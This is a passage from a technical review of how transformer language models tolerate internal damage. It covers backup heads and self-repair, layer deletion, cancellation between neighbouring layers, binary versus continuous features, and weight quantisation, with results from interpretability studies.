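E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ.

Here own_r is the part that doesn't depend on the adjusted neurons, and the slope γ_r measures how strongly the component responds to them. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these, so those components supported the right verdict more as the main signal weakened.

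An emergency backup's contribution would instead stay flat until the signal had largely failed, and then rise. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at the half-steps well, which suggests a smooth response. In GPT-2 small's circuit for names, seven of the ten heads that the method could test also followed a line, all with negative slopes.

Gong and colleagues' measurements fit a gradual response fairly well, although they describe the backup heads as dormant. The backups already contributed 0.57 logits in the intact model, and their response grew as the researchers removed one, two and then three name movers. Deleting a component outright shows only how the backups respond to its complete removal, so a gradual response can look like a switch.

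Ahmad and colleagues also found that renormalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. This doesn't directly contradict the 30% figure, because they swapped a signal for its opposite, which might not shorten the residual stream as much as removing a head does.

### Self-repair in larger models

Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters on the task of naming the right person. In each model, they removed enough name-copying heads to take away about 0.8 logits of direct contribution. They then repeated the test while freezing the heads that had responded most, and again while also freezing the copy-suppression heads. A frozen head keeps the output it had in the undamaged run.

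| Model | Contribution removed | Fall in margin | Fall with backups frozen | Fall with both frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the three smallest models, the margin rose slightly after the damage. In the three largest, more than half of the loss reached the output. One reason is that larger models had less suppression to release. Copy-suppression heads lowered the margin by about 1.1 logits in the smallest undamaged model but only 0.2 in the largest.

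Larger models still had backups, since freezing the backups made the damage worse at every model size. Gupta and colleagues suggest that more heads respond in larger models and that some of them cancel part of the repair, but they haven't tested this.

Another experiment kept the name-copying heads but rounded their weights to 4 bits, as engineers do to make models cheaper to run. This is closer to ordinary noise than deleting a head, because the heads still work, but less precisely. The share of the lost contribution that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest model to 91% in the largest, though not steadily. Larger models therefore tended to correct less of the error, whereas one might expect them to correct more if networks had learned a general way of correcting internal errors. However, these results cover only one task and models of up to 12 billion parameters.

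### Deleting and swapping layers

Language models can also tolerate losing a whole layer. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) either deleted a single layer from GPT-2 and Pythia models or swapped two neighbouring ones. Without retraining, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, except that deleting the first layer made the predictions almost useless. Swapping the last two layers was similarly destructive in Pythia but not in GPT-2. Among the layers in between, swapping two did less harm than deleting one, so the order of neighbouring layers matters less than having both.

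More recent models show the same pattern. *No Free Swap* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B kept 80.7% of its accuracy on four benchmarks after researchers removed five of its 36 layers, chosen because they were easy to interchange. In GPT-2 Medium, removing the first layer reduced accuracy by 18%, and removing the sixth reduced it by 1.6%.

The effect of skipping layers depends on which ones are skipped. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) describes LLaDA, a language model that fills in text in several passes instead of writing from left to right. With eight layers skipped, LLaDA kept 94% of its score on a maths benchmark if the method avoided skipping consecutive layers, and 40% if it didn't. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that a 36-layer model tolerated skipping or repeating some blocks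 of similar layers, but its accuracy collapsed when a block included layers from both sides of layer 6. Repeating layers 18 to 22 improved accuracy.

Much of this robustness probably comes from the residual stream. If a layer is missing, the stream passes unchanged to the next layer, which receives a vector close to its usual input. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes earlier evidence that image networks with residual connections still worked after layers were deleted, even if no layers had been missing during training. Convolutional networks without residual connections did not.

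Lad and colleagues suggest that the middle and later layers act as an ensemble, in which many components each contribute to the next-token prediction. Losing one component then makes little difference, even without repair. For example, if twenty layers each add 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and that logit leads the next highest by 3, the model can lose any one of those layers and still predict the same token, even if no other layer responds. An unchanged prediction after a layer is deleted is therefore good evidence that the model is insensitive to the loss, but weak evidence that later layers repair it.

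### Is self-repair error correction?

Apart from dropout, nothing in ordinary training removes a component, so a model gains no direct benefit from being able to work without one. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that a weight update might occasionally break a component, in which case networks with backups would lose less performance. They call this "natural dropout".

Most of the self-repair mechanisms have other possible uses. Copy suppression, for example, may help keep the model's confidence realistic. McDougall and colleagues found that removing the direct effect of head 7 in layer 10 changed GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to underconfident. They also suggest that the head may exist to stop earlier layers from repeating words too readily.

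Rushing and Nanda propose that backup heads could be a by-product of iterative inference, in which each layer refines the prediction in the current state. Several heads may be able to copy a name, and the output of the first one to do so signals that the name has been copied. If researchers remove that head, the signal is missing and a later head copies the name instead. As evidence, they found heads that contribute less when they receive their own output as extra input. They also gave the backup heads the version of the residual stream that the name movers usually receive, and the backups started copying names. However, some basic heads, such as those that copy information from the previous token, don't seem to have any self-repair.

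Self-repair could correct errors even if it is a by-product, depending on where the compensation gets its information. Suppose the main path contributes λ = 1 to the answer and a later component subtracts 0.7λ. An error of 0.1 in λ shrinks to 0.03, but the signal also shrinks, from 1 to 0.3. The error is still 10% of the signal because the contraction is not selective and shrinks both by the same factor.

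If the later component also adds 0.7 from a source that doesn't depend on the main path, the normal output becomes 1 and the same error is only 3% of it. Backup heads can add this kind of independent contribution because the experimenters leave the name in the sentence. The heads produce the answer again from the input, much as the looped maze networks did after losing their state. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiment, when the main neurons carried the opposite answer, all four models still favoured the right verdict by a little under half of the original margin.

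Self-repair by backup heads resembles von Neumann's redundancy more than a logic gate's restoration, but it differs from majority voting. Backup heads do less while the main heads are working, instead of doing the same work at the same time as voting copies do. The heads' outputs are also summed, so a wrong output still changes the result, while a majority vote would discard it completely.

Some groups of heads share their work more equally. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines models that answer questions about images when the picture conflicts with general knowledge. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing a group of 21 heads changed many answers, and in 85.5% of those cases, removing any single head in the group was not enough to change the answer. PaliGemma 3B had much less redundancy. The figure there was 35.3%, and one head accounted for most of the group's effect.

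### What self-repair does to ablation studies

Self-repair makes ablation underestimate a component's importance. Removing GPT-2 small's three name movers lowers the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, so by this test they account for just 11% of it. Ablation can also miss the backups, because removing one has little effect while the name movers are working.

Rushing and Nanda consider self-repair a less serious problem for studies that only sort components into important and unimportant ones. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even if repair hides part of their effect. But on some narrow tasks the repair is almost complete, so an important head could look irrelevant.

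Measuring only a component's direct effect avoids the problem but misses everything the component does through later layers. Wang and colleagues' path patching gives researchers more control by changing a head's output only along chosen routes through the network, for example from that head straight to the logits, while other heads receive the original output. Researchers can measure how much later components compensate by freezing them at their original outputs and comparing the result with an ordinary ablation. Freezing only the LayerNorm divisor isolates its share of the compensation.

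Gong and colleagues look for hidden backup heads by removing each candidate head twice, once from the intact model and once after removing the main heads. This method identified GPT-2 small's known backups with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that examined only the intact model. In eight other models, they used their method to find heads that help continue repeated text. Adding these heads to an incomplete circuit worked better than adding random heads in all eight models, and better than adding the next most obvious heads for the task in five.

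The measured effect also depends on what replaces the head's output. Setting the output to zero can greatly reduce the norm of the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda recommend against it because they found cases where it raised the correct logit even though the head had been helping. Wang and colleagues used the head's average output on similar sentences with unrelated names, which removes the information about which person is which but keeps whatever the head always adds. Others use the head's output on a randomly chosen text.

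Ahmad and colleagues point out that none of these methods controls how strongly the experimenter disturbs the signal. Suppose a neuron has a value of 3 for true statements and 1 for false ones. On a true statement, setting it to the average of 2 removes the signal and gives λ = 0. Setting it to zero gives λ = −2, well past the value for false statements. An experimenter who meant to remove the signal has instead reversed and doubled it, and later components respond to that change.

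## Layers that cancel part of the previous layer's output

Later layers undo some of what earlier layers write even in an undamaged network, unlike self-repair, which is a response to damage. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven families of open language models, each layer tends to write a vector partly opposed to the one the previous layer wrote. They call this the Transformer Layer Correction Mechanism, although the cancelled part may not have been an error.

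### Comparing neighbouring layers

A layer's contribution is everything that its attention and MLP add to the residual stream. If x_i is the stream before layer i, the contribution is

c_i = x_{i+1} − x_i.

Patrawala and colleagues compared the contributions of two layers on the same token by their cosine similarity,

cos(c_i, c_j) = (c_i · c_j) / (‖c_i‖ ‖c_j‖).

The cosine between two layers' contributions is positive when they reinforce each other, zero when they are perpendicular, and negative when they oppose each other. Averaged over about 100,000 tokens, the cosine between neighbouring layers was around −0.2 in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 models, and as low as −0.4 for some pairs. Layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or reinforced each other. The cancellation was strongest in the first two-thirds of each network.

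A cosine of −0.2 means modest cancellation. If the two contributions are equally long, the second shortens the first by 20% along the first's direction. A component with as little as 4% of the second's squared length can produce this reduction. At −0.4, the figures are 40% and 16%.

The cosines for individual tokens and layers also form two groups, which the average doesn't show. There is a large peak near −0.2 and a smaller one near +0.1, with a dip at about −0.1. The researchers therefore counted any value below −0.1 as cancellation.

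The researchers used two null models to check whether chance could produce a cosine of −0.1 between consecutive layers' contributions. If contributions pointed in independent random directions in Llama 3.1 8B's 4,096 dimensions, the cosine would have a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016, so −0.1 would be about six standard deviations from zero. But 500 to 800 dimensions hold most of the variation in a layer's contributions, which makes accidental overlaps larger. The second null model accounts for this by comparing one layer's contribution on one token with the next layer's on a different token. This gives a standard deviation of 0.033, which puts −0.1 about three standard deviations out. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but neither result shows that one layer responds to the other. Both layers read much of the same residual stream, and something written there earlier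 could lead them to write opposing vectors.

### Where cancellation appears

Training produces the cancellation. OLMo 7B showed no consistent sign of it at step 33,000, 5% of the way through training. By step 135,500, after about 0.5 trillion tokens, it had appeared in the middle of the network, and it then strengthened and spread to more layers.

GPT-2 and Phi models don't show this cancellation. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout may be the reason, because GPT-2 and Phi-3 both apply it to the outputs of attention and MLPs. Phi-3 otherwise follows the design of Llama 2. Dropout could make exact cancellation unreliable, since some of the values a layer would cancel may be missing. But two model families are little evidence, and a proper test would train the same model with and without dropout. GPT-2 does have activation plateaus, so plateaus don't depend on this kind of cancellation.

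The amount of cancellation varies by token. In Llama 3.1 8B's answers to 100 writing prompts, the later layer cancelled part of the earlier layer's output in an average of 16.7 of the model's 31 pairs of neighbouring layers on the token "202", 12.4 on a line break, 7.6 on "sustainability" and none on the marker that opens every sequence. Numbers, dates and punctuation generally ranked high. The researchers note that the meaning of these tokens depends on the surrounding text, since "202" may be the start of a year or the end of a longer number. In long documents, cancellation rose by about one pair for every 1,000 tokens of preceding text.

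Some token counts fit this explanation poorly. "Jul" and "Today" rank near the top even though they have little text before them. Their counts, 14 and 13, were the same in all 100 documents, probably because both tokens come from an identical header at the start of each one.

### Strengthening and weakening the previous layer

To test for a direct response, Patrawala and colleagues replaced one layer's normal contribution, a, with (1 + α)a in the next layer's input. Setting α = −1 removed the contribution, and setting α = 1 doubled it.

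The next layer's opposition to a grew almost linearly with α up to α = 2, then began to weaken. When a was missing, the cosine became positive in some layers, mostly early ones, meaning that the next layer wrote part of a itself.

So the next layer responds to the previous one, but a linear response has no discrete levels to restore a signal to. Like the linear responses in self-repair, it shrinks a real difference between two texts by the same factor as an error.

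### Which directions cancel

That test scaled the whole contribution at once. To find out whether the next layer treats parts of it differently, the researchers used its Jacobian J. A small change Δ in the layer's input changes its contribution by about JΔ. They took the symmetrised version,

S = ½(J + Jᵀ),

which has perpendicular eigenvectors and real eigenvalues. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the layer writes λ times the change. The original change also stays in the residual stream, so 1 + λ of it remains along that direction. An eigenvalue of −1 means complete cancellation, 0 leaves the change alone, and 0.5 makes it half as large again.

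For 50 pairs of neighbouring layers with cancellation, Patrawala and colleagues examined the fifty directions in which the previous layer's contribution was largest. The eigenvalues clustered around −1, with a smaller cluster around +0.5, so the next layer erases some parts of the contribution and strengthens others. In 50 pairs without cancellation, the eigenvalues clustered around 0. However, the fifty directions held only a little over 15% of the contribution's variance. It is also unclear how large each part is, because they described the cancelled part as small in their 2025 conference abstract but the reinforced part as the smaller one in the 2026 version.

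Symmetrising the Jacobian also hides rotation. Take two directions and the Jacobian

J = [−1 −2; 2 −1],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Its symmetrised version has an eigenvalue of −1 in every direction, which suggests complete cancellation. But a change of (1, 0) makes the layer write (−1, 2), so the stream ends up with a change of (0, 2). The disturbance has doubled in size and turned by 90°.

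Rotation is common in real models. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed the Jacobians of whole layers, including the part of the stream that passes straight through, in Llama, OLMo and Gemma models. About 98% of the eigenvalues came in complex pairs, so the layers rotate disturbances as they stretch or shrink them. The paper also gives some evidence of contraction. In layers 5 to 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, roughly where cancellation is strongest, only 17% to 30% of the eigenvalues had a magnitude above 1. But these layers' input and output directions were poorly aligned, and in that case a disturbance can grow for a while even if every eigenvalue has a magnitude below 1. The calculation also gave each layer one token at a time, so it leaves out any effect of the surrounding text.

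### Why layers might cancel each other

Patrawala and colleagues propose that one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes the ones that don't fit the context. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might erase the first two. They call this propose-and-reject and say they didn't test it. It would explain why context-dependent tokens show more cancellation and why the next layer erases only some directions. But they haven't identified what the erased directions represent, so these might not be features that don't fit the context.

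Another possibility is that layers erase information that is no longer needed. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear example in a small four-layer model. One attention head in the first layer wrote a vector that stayed in the residual stream through the second layer. In the third, six of the eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and removed about 91% of it. When the researchers hid the first head's output from these six heads, most of the erasure stopped. Patrawala and colleagues object that erasure could happen at any later layer, whereas the cancellation they found happens mostly in the next layer, before other layers can use the information. Still, one layer might be enough if its attention heads copy the information to other tokens before its MLP erases it. The MLPs do most of the cancelling, and they cancel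 output from both the previous MLP and the attention just before them.

Evidence is mixed about which layers remove what earlier layers wrote. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found that after the first few layers of Llama 3.1 70B, layer contributions in the first half of the network mostly opposed the whole residual stream, while those in the second half reinforced it. This roughly matches the depth at which neighbouring layers cancel. But Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, examined the weights of 12 models and found that neurons that add more of the direction they read dominated the early-middle layers, while later layers tended towards neurons that remove it. Both results can be true if cancellation depends on many neurons acting together, which the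 weights of single neurons wouldn't reveal.

Cancellation could also limit the length of the residual stream, which grows exponentially from layer to layer according to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024). Two perpendicular contributions of length 5 add up to a vector of length 7.1, but if their cosine is −0.2, the sum has length 6.3. In most models, attention and MLPs read only a rescaled copy of the stream, so its length doesn't affect them. A layer might therefore add too much, and the next might remove some of it. Patrawala and colleagues think this is at most part of the explanation, because the next layer strengthens some directions instead of shrinking them all. Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 also show strong cancellation, even though they rescale the outputs of attention and MLPs. GPT-2 rescales the inputs, as most models do, and shows no cancellation.

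The explanation most like a logic gate is that each layer pulls the stream back towards a standard state. If every layer moved the whole stream 20% of the way back, the next layer would remove 20% of a layer's contribution, and the one after that would remove 20% of what was left. The cosine between the outputs of layers two apart would then be about −0.16, but the researchers found values around zero or above. Their results fit better if the next layer completely cancels the contribution along some directions and later layers leave the rest unchanged. Along a completely cancelled direction, the stream returns to a fixed value whatever the previous layer wrote. But a single fixed value can't store anything, as von Neumann observed of systems with one stable state, so the cancellation erases that layer's contribution in that direction.

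The evidence partly meets one of the four tests for error correction, contraction, but only in some directions and over one layer. Patrawala and colleagues didn't measure whether the final output is insensitive to the cancelled parts. They also found no sign of discreteness, since the two peaks are in the cosines and eigenvalues, not in the states. The next layer treats directions differently, but that counts as selectivity only if the directions it cancels carry noise.

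### Answers that change between layers

Cancellation between neighbouring layers is easy to confuse with a slower process, in which a model's middle layers favour one answer and its late layers another. Deng (2026) studied this slower process in *Wrong Before Right*, using 17 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and 278 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair differed only in a detail, such as a negation, that reversed the right answer. The models' internal preference often swung towards the wrong answer in the middle layers before late layers reversed it.

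Decoding an answer directly from a middle layer can be misleading, because the output step is made for the final layer's format. Deng therefore copied middle-layer states into a neutral prompt and found that they pushed the model towards the wrong word. For Llama, the swing was 0.023 by this measure, much smaller than the 0.72 from direct decoding.

Deng also weakened the contributions of the last 15% of layers. On questions about who did what to whom, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model then changed its answer on 29.3% of the items with the largest swings and 3.4% of those with the smallest. The late layers were therefore needed mainly where the middle layers had favoured the wrong answer.

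Reversing a wrong preference is different from correcting noise. Noise correction brings two runs on the same input back together after one has drifted. In Deng's models, the same layers produce the wrong preference whenever the model reads that prompt, so it isn't drift. Pulling the state back to the nearest level, as a logic gate does, would reinforce the wrong answer, so late layers have to move the state across the boundary between levels to reverse it.

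Deng's compression tests support this distinction. When Deng simplified the MLP weights in late layers, the items with large swings were more likely to fail. Rounding all the weights to 3 bits, which spreads small errors through the whole network, also caused many failures, but the size of the swing didn't predict which items failed.

The size of the swing also depends on a model's training. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, increased it in Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion or more parameters and slightly reduced it in Llama-3-8B. Changes in late layers can also make an answer worse. *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026) reports that when an image and text conflicted, late layers in models that read both sometimes replaced a correct answer based on the image with a wrong one based on the text.

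Models also revise their predictions on ordinary text. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) decoded the top prediction after each layer of four models. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens over 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time after the last layer. Later layers replaced roughly 60% to 80% of the early top predictions in these models. One of the four was GPT-2 XL, whose family lacks cancellation between neighbouring layers, so a model can replace early predictions without it.

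### Reading features from a single layer

Cancellation complicates any method that reads features from one layer. An SAE trained on that layer doesn't show which features the next layer will cancel. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why, in earlier work, a language model judged over half of an SAE's active features to be irrelevant or only vaguely related to the text. Errors in the SAE could also produce that result.

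Cancellation has also been proposed as an explanation for why steering can require up to ten times a feature's highest natural strength. Average cancellation is too weak to explain this, because making up for a 20% loss takes only 25% more steering. For cancellation to be the cause, the steering vector would have to lie mostly in directions that the next layer cancels completely. Another explanation is that activations sit on plateaus, where a push has little effect until it is large enough to reach the edge.

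A component's direct effect on the logits can be misleading for the same reason. In the four-layer model, the first-layer head appeared to raise the logit of "bottom" after "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". When Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its apparent effect stayed the same. The head was writing a vector that happened to favour "bottom" regardless of its input, and later heads removed most of that vector.

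Transcoders may handle cancellation better than SAEs. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that learns to predict a component's output from its input, using a few learned features at a time. An SAE describes only the vector that an MLP writes, whereas a transcoder can in principle represent the rule that the MLP removes a feature when that feature is present in the residual stream.

In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) compared transcoders with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on models with up to 2 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 2B, they used written explanations of the features to identify the passages where each feature was active. This worked 79.6% of the time for transcoders and 75.8% for SAEs. Replacing the MLP's output with the transcoder's raised the model's prediction loss by 0.53%, compared with 1.60% for the SAE. But these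 transcoders had an extra linear path from input to output. In Pythia-160M, transcoders without that path raised the loss more than SAEs did, although their features were still easier to explain. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that published comparisons rank the methods differently.

None of this shows that cancellation causes the transcoders' advantage. If cancellation were the cause, the advantage should be smaller in GPT-2, where layers don't cancel part of the previous layer's output.

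Patrawala and colleagues see most promise in cross-layer transcoders, whose features read the stream at one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. One such feature could describe both a vector and its later removal. But *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model with a known mechanism, that this design can replace a multi-step computation with a set of single-step shortcuts. In the case of cancellation, such a shortcut could predict both layers' outputs correctly without showing that the second layer was responding to the first.

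## Which features are nearly on or off, and which are continuous

The correcting layers in Hänni and colleagues' theory can round features to their proper levels because the theory covers only binary features. Whether a trained network could correct errors this way depends on how many of its features are nearly on or off.

### Noise on a bounded signal

Noise during training can produce a two-level code. In *Semantic Hashing* (2007), Salakhutdinov and Hinton trained a network to compress a document's word counts into a short code and then reconstruct the counts from it. Each code unit passed its input u through the logistic function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), whose output lies between 0 and 1. In the last stage of training, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 4 to u.

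This noise changes the sign of an input of 1 about 40% of the time, so a unit that uses inputs between −1 and +1 conveys very little information. If the inputs are −10 and +10, the sign changes only 0.6% of the time. Even when noise lowers an input from 10 to 6, the output only falls from 0.99995 to 0.998. Making each input strongly positive for some documents and strongly negative for others therefore protects the code from noise. Training pushed the inputs toward these extremes, and the researchers could then reduce each output to a single bit.

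*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster et al., 2016) compared networks trained with and without noise on the messages they sent each other. The networks played prisoners who could communicate only through a light switch. Their messages were continuous during training and single bits afterwards. With noise, the message values split into two groups during training, but without it they stayed near the centre, so the logistic function alone didn't produce the two groups.

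This mechanism needs a function that levels off at both ends. If a unit's output could grow without limit, the network could use values from −1,000 to 1,000, and the unit could convey hundreds of different values despite noise of 4. The activation functions in most language models level off only at the bottom. Ordinary training also adds little noise to activations, apart from dropout in some models. Interference between features in superposition might act as noise, but the network can learn to reduce it by changing the features' directions.

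### How many levels are best

Information theory gives the best set of levels for a given amount of noise. Suppose a sender transmits a number between −A and A, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to it. Smith proved in 1971 that the sender conveys the most information with a finite set of values, not the whole range. According to the review of later work in *An Improved Lower Bound on Cardinality of Support of the Amplitude-Constrained AWGN* (Wang, Barletta and Dytso, 2025), two values, −A and A, are best only if A is at most about 1.665. The best set then has three values, −A, 0 and A, until A reaches about 2.786, and more than three for larger A.

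So two levels are best only when the noise is at least 60% as large as the strongest signal. Dytso, Yagli and colleagues (2019), in *The Capacity Achieving Distribution for the Amplitude Constrained Additive Gaussian Channel*, proved that the number of values is at least

√(1 + 2A²/(πe)).

That means at least 5 values for A = 10 and 49 for A = 100. If a feature's strength runs from 0 to 1 and interference acts like Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.02, A is 25 and the best code has at least 13 levels. Weak interference therefore favours a code with many discrete levels, which is closer to von Neumann's staircase than to an on/off switch.

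The result also changes in many dimensions. If the limit applies to a vector's total length and the noise is equally strong in every direction, the best vectors lie on a finite number of concentric spheres, so their length is discrete but their direction can vary continuously. This case is closer to a transformer, because normalisation gives each layer a vector of roughly fixed length. If each coordinate had a separate limit instead, each would have its own discrete levels. But the theorem is about transmitting as much information as possible, whereas a language model only has to keep what helps it predict text.

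### Growing weights and Bayesian simplicity

Attention can become nearly discrete without any noise. William Merrill and colleagues reported in 2021 that the weights of T5, a language model, grew steadily during training. The softmax function turns an attention head's scores into shares of attention that depend only on the differences between scores. If two tokens' scores differ by 1, the token with the higher score gets 73% of the attention. Scores come from multiplying two sets of weights together, so doubling both sets raises the difference to 4 and the share to 98%. Doubling them again raises the difference to 16 and the share to almost exactly 100%.

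In the limit of large weights, an attention head divides its attention equally among the tokens with the highest score and ignores the rest. Merrill and colleagues call this saturation, and found that the internal states of trained transformers were close to those of their saturated versions. Saturation makes the choice of tokens discrete, but the information that the head copies from them can remain continuous. For example, a head that attends equally to 100 tokens can output their average, which may be almost any value. Larger weights don't give a ReLU layer discrete levels either, because doubling its weights and offsets only doubles its output.

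Daniel Murfet argues in *Simple versus Short* that Bayesian learning can favour programs that correct errors as they run. A Bayesian learner gives each region of possible programs a probability that depends on how many programs in it fit the data well. Murfet considers an idealised computer that misreads a symbol of its own program with probability h. If one misreading spoils the answer, the error rate is roughly proportional to h. If the program can tolerate one misreading, it takes at least two to spoil the answer, so the error rate is roughly proportional to h².

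To keep errors below 0.01%, the first program needs h below about 0.01%, while the one that tolerates a misreading needs h below only about 1%. The range of nearby programs that work well enough is therefore a hundred times as wide for the tolerant program, which raises its probability. Murfet says it is unknown whether training a neural network also makes error-tolerant solutions more likely, and suggests backup heads as a possible sign that it does. The argument doesn't specifically support on/off features, since a program can also tolerate misreadings by running several times and taking a majority vote. It also concerns errors in the program, which are more like errors in a network's weights than errors in its activations.

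### Two peaks, or a strength that doesn't matter

A feature can be called binary in two senses. The first is that the distribution of its strength has two peaks, one near zero and one higher, with few values in between. The second is that later layers respond only to whether the feature is present, and not to its exact strength. The input to a TTL gate is binary in the second sense even if its voltages are widely spread, because the gate treats every valid 1 the same way. Conversely, a network's sentiment scores could form two peaks, for good and bad reviews, and later layers might still need the exact score to process a mixed review.

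A histogram of SAE activations is poor evidence of whether a feature is nearly on/off or continuous. The SAE sets most features to exactly zero on each token, so a peak at zero would appear even if the model had no clear "off" level. Michael Pearce, who worked on a method for measuring how much information SAE activations contain, notes that encoding an on/off feature takes at most one bit per token, and encoding a more spread-out feature takes more. For example, a feature that is on for 1% of tokens takes 0.08 bits per token if it has only one "on" level, and 0.12 if its strength is spread evenly over 16 levels. The researchers rounded all activations to the same precision, which they chose by how much rounding changed the loss. The result describes the distribution of each feature's strength, but doesn't show which features the model uses as on/off switches.

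### Rounding features to on and off

A more direct test is to replace a feature's strength with one of two values and measure the damage. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes such a test on small transformers trained on Python code with most of their weights set to zero. The researchers reduced each model to the parts needed for a simple choice, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. They then gave every remaining value x two levels, ℓ and r, and replaced it with

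ℓ if x < (ℓ + r)/2, and r otherwise.

Training adjusted the levels while the steps were gradually made sharper. The models could often still do the task, although the results were noisy and performance fell on some tasks. Among models with the same number of nonzero weights, those with more weights in total generally tolerated rounding better.

Some values that didn't round well to two levels were still easy to understand. One value in a bracket-counting circuit had three levels: outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list. Others grew continuously along the text, which helped attention favour recent tokens. These experiments show that a circuit can work with two levels per value, but the conditions were favourable. Each task was a choice between two answers, and the models had a step that set all but the largest activations to zero.

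*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) trained SAEs and transcoders whose features could only be 0 or 1. Inserting these into SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, raised its prediction loss more than inserting versions with continuous features. Either at least some of the information in the features' strengths mattered to the model, or the binary versions failed to find the right features.

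The binary features were easier to explain on average, but some were active on more than half of all tokens and had no clear meaning. No continuous feature in the comparison was active on more than 10% of tokens. When Quirke and colleagues gave more weight to features that were active more often, the advantage of the binary features disappeared or reversed. They suspect that forcing features to be binary moves information from how strongly features activate into these frequent features. But in a single run on a larger model with 1.7 billion parameters, the binary features remained easier to explain with this weighting.

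Knowing which features are on is enough for some purposes. After further training of both the binary and continuous transcoders, classifiers identified concepts better from binary features than from continuous ones at three of the four layers tested. Quirke and colleagues suggest that a mixture of binary and continuous features may work best.

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, trained a similar binary network on Llama 3.2 activations. They report no significant loss of information compared with ordinary SAEs, but their results vary greatly by layer. At layer 11, the binary network's reconstruction error was about the same as a standard ReLU SAE's. At layer 14, its error was 0.04, compared with 0.00003 for the ReLU SAE and 0.03 for another common type of SAE.

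Cho and colleagues also let each feature have more levels. At layer 11, the error fell from 0.0110 with one bit per feature to 0.0077 with two and 0.0066 with four, so three-quarters of the improvement came from having four levels instead of two. The number of active features fell from 5,464 with one bit to 2,841 with four. They interpret this as evidence that a binary network splits a continuous property across several features, and that more levels allow the network to merge them again. The error measures how well the network rebuilt the activations, not how well Llama worked with the rebuilt versions.

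### What low-precision weights show

A common way to round a model's weights to b bits each is to divide the largest weight in each group by 2^(b−1) − 1 to get a step size, then round every weight to the nearest multiple of it. If the largest weight is 1, the steps are about 0.008 apart at 8 bits and 0.14 at 4 bits. Many models still work well with 8-bit or 4-bit weights. In 2024, researchers at Microsoft trained BitNet b1.58, a language model with weights limited to −1, 0 and 1.

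Limiting weights to −1, 0 or 1 doesn't make the models' internal states digital. A neuron that adds up 1,000 continuous inputs with these weights can still produce any total in a wide range. BitNet b1.58 also rounds its activations, but to 8 bits, which leaves up to 256 levels for each number.

Rounding errors also tend to cancel. At 4 bits, with steps of 0.14, a typical error in a weight is about 0.04. If 1,000 inputs each have a strength of 1 and the errors are independent, the total error is typically about 1.3. If all the weights are about 0.3 and the inputs have the same sign, the signal is about 300, so the output can be accurate even if no layer restores drifted values. Good performance at low precision is therefore evidence that a model tolerates small errors, but not that it has a small set of states.

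In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) tested how rounding a model's weights affects its features. Duan ran the original and rounded versions of two models on the same text and read the features of both with the same SAE. A feature "survived" if its strengths in the two versions had a correlation above 0.9. If rounding only added independent noise, a feature could survive noise up to 48% as large as the normal variation in its strength. The table also shows the change in perplexity. Lower perplexity means a model predicts text better.

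| Bits per weight | Pythia-70M, features surviving | Pythia-70M, perplexity | Gemma-2-2B, features surviving | Gemma-2-2B, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | +1.0% | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | +2.3% | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | +14.7% | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | +71.2% | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | +371.1% | 12.4% | +46.1% |

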